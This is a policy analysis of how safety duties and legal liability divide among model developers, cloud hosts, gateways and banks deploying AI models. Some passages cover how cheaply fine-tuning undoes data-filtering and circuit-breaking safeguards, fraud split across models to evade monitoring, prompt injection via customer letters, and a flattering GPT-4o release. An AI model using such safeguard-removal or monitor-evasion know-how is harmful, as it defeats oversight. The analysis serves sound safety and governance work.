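| Limits on tools | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Human review | Bank; the provider's staff may read flagged text | Bank; the host's staff may read flagged text | Bank | Bank | Bank |
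| Incident reporting | Bank tells the developer, which can fix the model for everyone | Bank tells the host and the developer, which can only offer a new version | Bank tells the modifier or developer | Within the bank | Bank must first find out which model failed |
| Withdrawal | Developer, for every customer | Host, for its own customers | Bank, for its own copy | Bank | Router's operator can stop using one model |

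Once the weights leave the developer, the developer can no longer see the traffic, and it can't repair or withdraw every copy. Filtering and monitoring pass to the cloud host in build (b) and to the bank in build (c), where nobody else will do them if the bank doesn't. The bank has the same control over tools and human review in every build, so these are the most dependable measures for a firm that expects to change models.

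If the router sends one step of a planned fraud to Claude and the next to Kimi, neither model's host sees the pattern. The bank can detect it by monitoring conversations before they reach the router, but it has to realize that its suppliers can't.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A bank that downloads a model gets only the safeguards that the developer built into the weights. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical risk mitigation for open-weight models immature. Most safeguards that developers add after pretraining fail within a few hundred weight updates when the model is trained further. Filtering the pretraining data has held up better.

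For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filters flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, the looser filter kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

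The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats they did no better than chance, at least when they had to assess each possible answer separately. The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about it. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

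A smaller experiment in the same paper may matter more to firms. The researchers fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, much as a company might train a model on its own harmless documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. So a bank that fine-tunes a filtered model on mortgage questions probably won't accidentally give it dangerous knowledge of biology, even if the fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals.

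Filtering training data doesn't help much when the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, and the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Most of a bank's concerns are about tendencies of this kind.

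It's also unclear how well the results carry over to commercial models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models weren't trained as chatbots and weren't competitive with other models of their size. Casper and colleagues, two of whom led *Deep Ignorance*, cite a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

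Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to strengthen the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which may reassure developers who worry that a model has to understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it.

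In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi went a step further and made the model actively worse at medicine while it was learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, changing the weights so that the model predicted those documents less well. They then counted how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

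| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

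Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did. But the 2.09 million tokens needed to restore it are only about 0.01% of what it read in pretraining, and an attacker could process them with very little compute. These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. The test here measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which may improve just because the model picks up their style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with questions.

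The main reason for doubt is the low cost of an attack. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that anyone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. They estimate that one full fine-tuning run would take close to 10 hours on a single processor and cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had accepted that computing wouldn't be much of an obstacle but argued that obtaining good data would be. Their own data came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would also need the expertise to assemble something truly dangerous.

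Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on specialized models, which research on the method had mostly ignored. Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and their developers typically release the weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The safeguard was weak because the researchers could easily obtain the missing data.

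### What hosts and gateways do by default

A cloud host can take over some of the safety work that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer do. How much it does by default varies a lot, even within one company. The table draws on documentation from Microsoft and OpenRouter and, for Amazon, on Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (2025).

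| Service | Default safeguard | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft sells directly, including some from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral | Content filters and abuse monitoring | Only approved customers can turn the filters off |
| Other language models on Microsoft's pay-per-token service | Content filters | Any customer can turn them off |
| Models on machines the customer rents from Microsoft | None | The customer can add filters |
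| DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's service, March 2025 | Amazon recommends filters | The customer sets them up |
| OpenRouter | Screening for child sexual abuse material | Applies even to customers who choose zero data retention |

The same open-weight model can therefore come with or without filters, depending on which deployment option the bank chooses. Even with the pay-per-token option, the filters apply only if the bank's software connects through a particular Microsoft interface.

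The default filters also cover only a few kinds of harm. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, they check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and block text of medium severity or worse. A request for help forging a payslip doesn't fit any of these categories, so a bank that keeps the defaults may have little protection against an assistant that helps customers commit fraud.

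Microsoft also offers checks for attempts to break a model's rules and for instructions hidden in documents. For agents built with its own tools, it can scan the user's message, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer, though the two tool checks are still in preview. An agent's settings completely replace those of the model it runs on, so if the bank writes its own settings for the agent and leaves out the check on tool responses, Microsoft won't scan the customer's letter when a tool fetches it.

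Microsoft monitors the models it sells directly for repeated signs of abuse, whether or not the customer has fine-tuned them. An AI model reviews samples of suspicious text, and Microsoft employees may read some of it. Approved customers can opt out of the human review and the storage it requires. Microsoft doesn't pass any of the text to the models' developers, so if a bank uses a DeepSeek model this way, Microsoft does all the monitoring in DeepSeek's place.

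Gateways could monitor even more, because they see requests to many models. But OpenRouter generally doesn't store the text of prompts and answers unless the customer opts in or its screening flags possible child abuse material. For certain models, OpenRouter or the host may also keep text to prevent abuse, though customers can exclude those models in their settings. OpenRouter does record the size and timing of every request, so it may be able to tell that an account is running an agent, but not what the agent is doing. Storing so little text protects customers' privacy, but it also means a gateway may miss a fraud spread across several models.

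### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Over the first four days, customers on Vercel's gateway sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8, an established Anthropic model. On June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

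Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the jailbreak to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and it objected that such a narrow problem shouldn't lead to a recall. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, but it shows how quickly a closed model can be withdrawn.

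*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and that access began returning on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had added a classifier to block attempts to exploit the model, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic could place the classifier between customers and the model, so customers didn't have to install anything.

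None of this would work for Kimi K3. Moonshot could close its own service, and a government could order cloud hosts to stop offering the model and websites to delete the files. That would make Kimi harder to get, but a bank or criminal with a downloaded copy of the weights could keep running it without contacting Moonshot. Authorities would have to find each copy, including altered ones saved under other names. A new classifier would protect only those users who chose to install it.

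Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because the weights are public and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. A closed model would be just as hard to recall if somebody stole its weights and published them.

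Central withdrawal disrupts customers, though. A bank that had built its assistant on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening, and many firms need weeks to make a replacement work properly. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a bank that had already tested its assistant on Opus 4.8 could have switched at once. A bank with its own copy of Kimi would have had no interruption, because nobody could have forced that copy to stop, even in an emergency.

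### How much traffic can developers see?

OpenRouter's figures allow a rough estimate of how much use developers can still monitor. Assume that they see all the traffic to closed models and none of the traffic to open-weight ones. In the week of November 23, 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens on the gateway, so developers could monitor

100% − 78% = 22%

of tokens. Measured by spending, they could monitor nearly three-quarters. Both figures cover only OpenRouter, which carries a small part of the whole market.

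DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers run their own open-weight models for some customers and can see that traffic. When a cloud partner hosts a closed model, however, the developer may never receive the text. The assumption is therefore wrong for both open and closed models. OpenRouter and a host also process every request in the 78%, so they could monitor those requests if they chose to.

Neither figure measures risk, because both can change while the assistants do the same jobs and make the same mistakes. The share of spending depends on prices. If closed models halved in price and customers changed nothing else, developers' share would fall from about 75% to 60%. The share of tokens depends on how often agents reread their earlier work. If less rereading halved the tokens used by agents on open-weight models, developers' share would rise from 22% to 36%.

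Harm also isn't spread evenly over tokens. If misuse were equally common everywhere, developers would be in a position to see 22% of it. If it were five times as common per token on open-weight models, perhaps because criminals prefer models that no developer is watching, the share would be

22 ÷ (22 + 5 × 78) ≈ 5%

If it were instead five times as common on closed models, perhaps because the most harmful projects need the most capable models, the share would be

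(5 × 22) ÷ (5 × 22 + 78) ≈ 59%

Nobody has published the misuse rates needed to tell which is closer. The seriousness of each case also matters, because a short instruction to empty an account can do more harm than a longer question about opening hours. OpenRouter's data leaves out criminals who run downloaded models at home.

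## Who is legally responsible for a model that has been adapted?

Suppose a customer of a European bank can't log in to the bank's app, and the bank's assistant advises a factory reset of the phone. The reset erases ten years of family photos that weren't backed up. The customer wants compensation, while a regulator may want to know who should have tested the assistant. In the EU, different laws cover these two questions. Product liability law determines who has to compensate the customer, and the AI Act sets duties that authorities enforce with fines.

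Responsibility under both laws depends on more than who last changed the weights. A bank can take on heavy duties under the AI Act just by using an unmodified model for a new purpose, but it can also fine-tune a model without taking on any of a model developer's duties.

### Duties under the AI Act

The Act assigns most duties to "providers", a broader term than "developers". According to the definition that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, a provider is an organization that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. If the bank builds an assistant from Claude and gives it the bank's name, Anthropic is the model's provider, and the bank is probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant.

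The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it for the authorities, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from only the first two duties. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching any of these duties since August 2, 2026.

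Separate rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act's list, adds that the provider must keep logs, register the system and have it checked against the Act's requirements before it reaches the market (a conformity assessment). Deployers have fewer duties. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and stop using it if it becomes a risk.

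None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Most systems already in use on those dates are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

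An assistant that explains fees and helps with logins isn't on the high-risk list. The duty most relevant to it today is transparency, which means customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended, makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system if the deployer puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. A deployer can change a system's purpose without changing the model's weights.

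National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. If the bank rewrites its prompt so that the assistant scores loan applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model underneath is still unmodified Claude. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a similar example, in which a company uses a general chat system to rank job applicants. (Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft supported the series it belongs to.)

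Many cases are less clear. Schnurr describes human resources staff who rank candidates themselves but have a general assistant summarize the résumés, and doubts that this is close enough to hiring to count as high-risk. Loan officers who have an assistant summarize payslips would be in the same position. If all such uses counted, many ordinary deployers would become providers. Agents make the problem worse, because Article 25 assumes that somebody chose the system's purpose, while an agent with access to a firm's systems may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

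For a system that is already high-risk, responsibility depends on whether a change is "substantial". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr's list of possible triggers includes fine-tuning on different data, new tools, weaker filters and prompts that unlock new abilities.

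Whether a change requires a new assessment therefore depends largely on what the original covered. If it covered monthly retraining within set limits, the bank can retrain its credit tool every month without a new assessment. If it didn't cover replacing the underlying model, a vendor that switches from one version of GPT to the next may have to repeat the assessment. In June 2026, the Commission was still working on guidance about which changes require a new one.

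The rule also applies to each system separately. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one model scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide when to alert nurses. A planned update to the first model, which wouldn't count as substantial, can make the second unreliable even though nobody has changed it. A bank that connects several models could have the same problem.

When a new firm becomes the provider, the old provider loses that role but has to help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that it must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, and they add fines for refusing. However, the old provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance. The new provider would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to this help.

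Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. A bank that built a credit tool on Gemma would apparently need such an agreement with Google. A standard license that anyone accepts by downloading the weights probably doesn't include the required terms.

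### The one-third rule

A different test applies to general-purpose models. Under guidelines published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of such a model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). An indication of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

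For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

so the line is at 9 × 10²³. If the bank fine-tunes every weight on 100 million tokens, it uses

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

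which is 50,000 times below the line. P is the same in both calculations, so the bank could cross the line only by training on a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion. At a million messages a month and 30 tokens a message, its customers would need almost 14,000 years to write that much.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² is 27 times lower than the one based on its actual training compute, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can make the test stricter for its customers.

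Even the lower threshold is far above the computation most firms use to adapt a model. The guidelines also allow firms to estimate computation from processor time. Backbase used 360 hours of processor time, about 1.3 million seconds, to make FinRAG-12B. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100, that is at most 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about a twenty-fifth of the lower threshold.

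A firm that adapts a model enough to become legally responsible for it has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the firm takes on the full duties for such models and has to notify the Commission. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. So for nearly all fine-tuned models, the developer has to document the original version, but the model rules don't require anyone to document or test the new one. The high-risk rules will eventually cover a fine-tuned model that scores loan applicants, but not one that tells customers how to fix their phones.

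Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. A short training run can remove many of a model's refusals, while training on trillions more tokens of text might only improve its Portuguese. In distillation, the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher, so a small model can learn a lot from a leading one while its official total stays low.

The Commission has reasons for using compute anyway. A firm can calculate it before training starts, and a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. A big training run also usually involves a lot of new data, which the documentation duties cover. A test of behavior would require agreement on which behaviors to measure, and every hobbyist would have to run it to learn whether the rules apply.

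The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission might still argue that a modification using less compute makes the modifier a provider if it strips the safeguards from a very capable model. In its FAQ, however, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies with the one-third threshold. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

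It may be unclear who counts as the modifier. Under the guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a developer's service. A bank that sends training examples to such a service but never receives the weights might not count as having modified the model.

### Compensation for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, so the old rules still apply on December 5. Some summaries say December 9, which was the date in the original text before the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. An assistant that the bank launched in 2025 can still come under the new rules if somebody later modifies it substantially, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

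The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the person doesn't use for work, such as the family photos.

A customer who suffers a purely financial loss, for example because an AI assistant wrongly said that paying off a mortgage early was free, would have to rely on contract law or other national rules. Such claims can succeed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

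The directive treats a modifier as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee.
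- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

This test doesn't depend on compute. The bank's fine-tuning run was 50,000 times too small to make the bank a model provider, but it could still be a substantial modification if it made the model more likely to give dangerous advice. Retraining the model to sound friendlier probably wouldn't be one, unless the model also stopped warning people about risks.

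Open-weight models are likely to cause arguments over the phrase "outside the manufacturer's control". Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control if it authorizes or consents to a modification. A claimant could argue that a developer who publishes weights under a license to alter them has consented to every later version. The developer would reply that general permission isn't the same as approving a particular change, and courts will have to decide between them.

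A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification didn't affect. This rule makes sense for a car whose engine catches fire after its owner replaced the brakes. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because fine-tuning for banking questions can change weights that also influence advice about phones. The modifier's best evidence may be a comparison with the original model, which it can make only if it kept a copy.

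A developer that still controls its model after release has fewer defenses against liability than one that doesn't. It can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. This affects developers of closed models most directly. The developer of an open-weight model can't update a copy that a bank runs itself, so it has a better argument that the product had left its control.

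Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model online could use this exemption. Google would have more trouble using it for Gemma, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it.

### Rules in the United States

American rules differ even more in whom they target. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 37 times the compute of the 30-billion-parameter example. All frontier developers must report critical incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law counts later fine-tuning toward the total, but a bank that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model almost certainly isn't a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in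 December 2025, also targets the developers of the most capable models.

Colorado focuses on use. In May 2026, it replaced its broad AI Act with a narrower law on automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Firms have to disclose more when such a tool contributes to an adverse outcome, which could be a refused loan or, as Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes, a loan on materially worse terms. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

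Developers still have duties under Colorado's new law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that they have to keep compliance records for three years, but no longer have to give deployers summaries of training data or lists of known harmful uses. A bank in Colorado may therefore learn less from its supplier than it would have under the old law. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time and a lawsuit by xAI doesn't delay it.

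Bank supervisors also focus on the user of a model. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to check the models they buy as well as the ones they build. The guidance was written for numerical models such as credit scores, so it fits a chatbot less neatly. Medical-device law depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device may need a new review, but the Food and Drug Administration can approve planned changes in advance, which lets the manufacturer retrain its model within agreed limits.

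| Rule | Who has the main duties | When fine-tuning matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Above about a third of the original compute |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider of the system; fewer for the deployer | If it affects compliance or changes the purpose |
| EU product liability (from December 9, 2026) | Manufacturer, including a substantial modifier | If the change was unforeseen and alters or increases the risk |
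| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | Rarely, for an ordinary firm |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) | Developer and deployer of a decision tool | The tool's use matters more |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | The bank | The bank has to check the model either way |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturer | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

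This table leaves out the White House accord of September 2026 because its commitments are voluntary. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but the accord itself doesn't entitle a bank's customer to compensation.

### Licenses and contracts

Contracts can shift costs between firms, but under the EU directive they cannot limit what a liable company owes the injured person. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others, and this is where contracts matter most. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends also using contracts to settle who carries the AI Act's burdens, since the law is not always clear.

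Open-weight licenses usually give the bank little protection. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license, which many other open-weight developers use. The license provides the software "as is", without warranties, and disclaims liability for damages as far as the law allows. A firm that passes the software on may offer its own customers a warranty, but it does so at its own risk and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. A vendor that fine-tunes gpt-oss and promises banks that the result is safe therefore can't pass the cost of that promise back to OpenAI.

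Closed developers and cloud hosts have offered more protection, but mainly against copyright claims. In late 2023, Anthropic said it would defend its business customers against such claims over their use of its services. Microsoft made a similar commitment to customers who used OpenAI's models through its cloud, if they kept certain safeguards in place, such as content filters. Neither promise would cover the lost photos, because nobody is suing the bank over copyright. The bank would need a clause covering harmful or inaccurate answers, which a large bank may be able to negotiate but a small one probably can't.

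The directive lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover money from a very small company that supplied it with defective software. If the bank buys a fine-tuned model from a startup, it should check whether the contract contains such a waiver. Even without one, the startup might not be able to pay a large claim.

### One bad answer, three builds

If the bank in the lost-photos example launched its assistant in January 2027, after the new liability rules took effect, it would probably be the manufacturer in all three builds, because it designed the assistant and put its name on it. The customer could claim against the bank without knowing which model the assistant uses. The bank could argue that bad advice is information and not a defective product, since the directive's recitals exclude the content of things like e-books. But the assistant is software that composed the advice itself,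 so the customer has a reasonable case that it malfunctioned.

The builds differ mainly in whom the bank can blame afterwards.

**In build (a)**, the bank adds its own prompt to a closed general model. The model's developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, but the bank's prompt could also be the cause. Perhaps the bank told the assistant to keep its answers under 30 words, and the model left out the warning about backups to stay within that limit. The bank could rerun the question with and without that instruction. If the warning appears only without it, the bank will struggle to recover anything from the developer.

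**In build (b)**, the bank runs an unmodified open-weight model on a cloud host. The customer could also claim against the model's developer, whatever the license says, but that might be difficult in practice if the developer is in China, as Moonshot is. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer or authorized representative in Europe liable. But the AI Act doesn't require an open-source developer to appoint a representative unless the model has systemic risk, so the customer may have nobody in Europe to pursue except the bank. The customer could plausibly claim against the host only if the host's own service had failed, for instance because a filter cut off the end of the answer.

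**In build (c)**, the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. The bank pays the customer whether or not fine-tuning caused the fault. If it tries to recover part of the money from the developer, the developer will argue that the model wasn't defective when it was released, so the bank should ask the original and fine-tuned versions the same question 1,000 times each. If the original omits the backup warning twice and the fine-tuned version omits it 40 times, fine-tuning looks responsible for most of the problem. If both omit it about 40 times, the bank has some evidence that it inherited the fault.

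If an outside firm such as Backbase did the fine-tuning, the same comparison could decide whether that firm is liable. Backbase would also want to know what the bank had added, because a model that always mentions backups in Backbase's tests may stop doing so once the bank pastes in an old help page that doesn't mention them.

Records could decide any of these disputes. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. In build (a), the developer or its cloud partner may hold some of the evidence, though perhaps for only 30 days. In build (c), the bank or its modifier holds all of it, including the original weights, the training examples, the test results and the conversation. A bank that deletes conversations quickly to protect its customers' privacy may also delete evidence it needs to defend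 itself.

The AI Act adds little in this case. The bank isn't a model provider in any of the builds, because even in (c) its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The assistant isn't high-risk either, so the bank didn't have to do a conformity assessment. A regulator could ask whether the assistant had told the customer that it was an AI, but the customer knew that before resetting the phone.

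## How should the work of safety be divided between developers and deployers?

Existing laws divide responsibility for a bank's assistant in several ways, but they don't settle which division would prevent the most harm for the least money. Economists and lawyers usually start from an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed around 1970, that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". A firm that has to pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them as long as prevention costs less.

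Suppose 1,000 banks use the same model, and it sometimes follows instructions hidden in customers' letters. The developer could retrain it for $1 million, or each bank could buy a filter for $5,000, for a total of $5 million. If both work equally well, the developer is the least-cost avoider. If only 100 banks used the model, the filters would cost $500,000 in total, and the banks would be the least-cost avoiders.

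*Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes the same point about product design, where one central change often takes less effort than constant care by every user. It reaches the opposite conclusion about deliberate misuse, because a malicious user can adapt to whatever the designer does but could refrain from misuse with almost no effort.

Research on AI doesn't point to one party either. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several studies in which developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. In those studies, operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers know more than operators do. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers AI providers unlikely to be the least-cost avoiders when their customers break securities laws. Both views can be right, because a stockbroker knows whether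 a trade is fraudulent and a model's developer usually doesn't.

### When one party can't do it alone

The principle works best when either party could do the whole job. But often each party's work is worth much more if the other does its part too. Suppose hidden instructions cost a bank $1 million a year. The developer can document the tricks that fool its model, and the bank can build checks against them. Each job costs $200,000. Either job alone prevents $100,000 of losses, but together they prevent $800,000.

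If the bank bears all the losses, it won't build the checks on its own, because it would spend $200,000 to save $100,000. The same is true of the developer. If they split the losses equally and each expects the other to act, each saves $350,000 by doing its part. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither will act, so sharing the losses may not be enough.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues from the economics of accidents that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it. But De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI, and that the best liability rule may change as the technology improves.

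The least-cost avoider may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. For example, a startup with $50,000 might fine-tune a model for banks that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss. A $20,000 test that removes the risk would be worthwhile, since the expected loss is $100,000. But the startup can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000, and it will probably skip the test.

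In principle, contracts could solve some of these problems. A bank that bears all the losses could pay the developer to document the tricks, and both would be better off. How well this works depends on how the two firms share the money and what work each can get away with leaving to the other.

### Sharing the revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modeled this relationship as a game with three steps:

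1. A developer and a specialist bargain over how to split the revenue from a product.
2. The developer builds a general model and chooses how much to invest in its performance.
3. The specialist adapts the model and chooses how much performance to add.

In one illustration, the developer gets 80% of the revenue. The developer brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. The product earns 25, of which the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5. Each firm pays for its own work, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

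A developer can gain by giving a specialist some of the revenue, even if the developer has all the bargaining power, because a specialist with no share does no work. If improvements cost the developer twice as much as the specialist, the developer's best share under the formulas is two-thirds. With its costs set to 1, the developer then earns a profit of 0.33, compared with 0.25 if it keeps all the revenue.

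In the 2023 game with many specialists, some improve the developer's model, some sell it without improving it, and some stay out of the market. The game is about performance, but the same incentives apply to safety if customers will pay for it.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator who sets a minimum level of safety. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer brings it to s₀, the specialist raises it to s₁, and revenue equals s₁. If the two split the revenue equally and have the same costs, their profits are

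developer: ½s₁ − s₀²

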